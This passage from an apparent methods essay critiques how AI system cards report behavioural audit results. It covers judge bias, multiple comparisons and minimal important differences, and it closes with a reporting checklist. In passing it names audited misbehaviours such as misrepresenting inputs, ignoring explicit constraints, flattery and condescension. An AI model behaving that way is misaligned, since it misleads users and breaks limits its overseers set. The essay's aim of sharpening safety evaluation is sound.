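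Intervals calculated from the spread of scores can't account for bias in the judge. The judge for Opus 5's audit was Mythos 5, which was also one of the models being compared. Variation between training runs matters less here, because the claims are about the particular models that Anthropic releases.

The card describes many differences in words. Opus 5 was "slightly" worse on misrepresenting its inputs, a difference Anthropic attributes to expected noise. It also ignored explicit constraints "slightly more" than Mythos 5, with no mention of noise. Readers can't tell from the word "slightly" whether a difference was detectable. "Significantly" is also unclear, because it can mean either statistically significant or large.

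The card compares Opus 5 mainly with three earlier models on 57 measures, which makes 171 comparisons. If the models were all the same, tests at the 5% level would still flag eight or nine differences, about half of them as regressions. The card mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. Chance is unlikely to explain Opus 5's broad improvement, but it could easily explain one or two slight regressions.

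The description of the audit also sets no threshold for an important difference. An audit that can detect 0.07 points will find many real differences that nobody would notice. Anthropic does report, however, that the audit found Opus 5 slightly more condescending than the other models, and that people who tried it before release had complained about its condescending tone. These complaints are an informal anchor, and suggest that this small difference was noticeable.

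In another case, Anthropic explained why it accepted a regression. Its safety filters pass some risky requests from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8, which made the combined system score slightly worse on some measures. Anthropic still considered the combined system safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable of causing harm. The explanation lets readers see the basis for the decision, even if they disagree with it.

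In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called Mythos 5.1 "a slight regression" from Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. The card's summary doesn't give the size of the difference, an interval or a threshold. An outside commentary, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, placed the model "slightly below Opus 5", which is no more precise. Anthropic had earlier described Mythos 5 as "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8, which is a claim of equivalence and therefore needs a margin.

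Verbal labels are also easy to get wrong. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of Mythos 5's card, which had described the alignment risk as "low" when the rating in the full assessment was "very low". In September, Anthropic used the same labels to report a real change, raising its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made the company less certain.

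Developers could give the common phrases fixed meanings:

| Phrase | Evidence it should require |
|---|---|
| Slight regression | The 95% interval excludes zero, and the whole interval is smaller than the MID for deterioration |
| Important regression | The whole 95% interval is beyond the MID for deterioration |
| Regression of unsettled importance | The 95% interval excludes zero but includes the MID |
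| Roughly comparable | The whole 90% interval lies between the MIDs for deterioration and improvement |
| Inconclusive | None of the above, and no equivalent result for an improvement |

A result can meet the conditions for both "slight regression" and "roughly comparable". The developer should then say that the change is real but negligible.

### Verdicts or intervals

Some researchers would drop verdicts and publish only estimates and intervals. The flattery example partly supports them. The verdict on the fall of 0.8 depended on a technical choice that moved the lower end of the interval from 0.52 to 0.49, although the evidence was practically the same. Different readers may also have good reasons to use different MIDs. Riesthuis and Cribbie favour these tests but accept that they are only as good as the threshold and its justification.

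Someone has to decide whether to release the model. Without a rule fixed in advance, a developer that wants to release it can describe an interval from 0.12 to 0.68 as a clear improvement and a similar interval in the wrong direction as a minor regression. A fixed rule prevents this and has known error rates.

The best compromise is probably to publish the estimate and interval for every trait, but give a verdict only for the main measures, where the developer has justified a minimal important difference (MID) beforehand. A release decision should require evidence that important traits haven't worsened by more than the MID. For the other traits, the smallest equivalence margin the data support is more informative than "no significant change".

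The invented developer could write: "Our recipe lowered the average flattery score by 0.4 points (95% interval 0.12 to 0.68). Readers in our panel noticed differences of about 0.5 points, so we don't know whether users will notice the improvement."

### A reporting checklist

A report on a change in a model's behaviour should include:

- the claim, and whether it concerns a checkpoint, a training recipe or a single scenario
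- the numbers of scenarios, rollouts and training runs
- the versions of the models, judge and rubric, with any cut-offs and the treatment of refusals
- both scores, the difference between them and its 95% interval, in points on the original scale
- the sources of error that the interval covers, and those it leaves out
- the MID for improvement and for deterioration, with who set them, how, when and how precisely
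- the planned tests, and any changes to the plan after the results came in
- the number of traits tested, including those without interesting results
- the judge's errors on each model, measured against human labels
- the results on scenarios written by outsiders
- the individual scores, so that readers can apply their own thresholds
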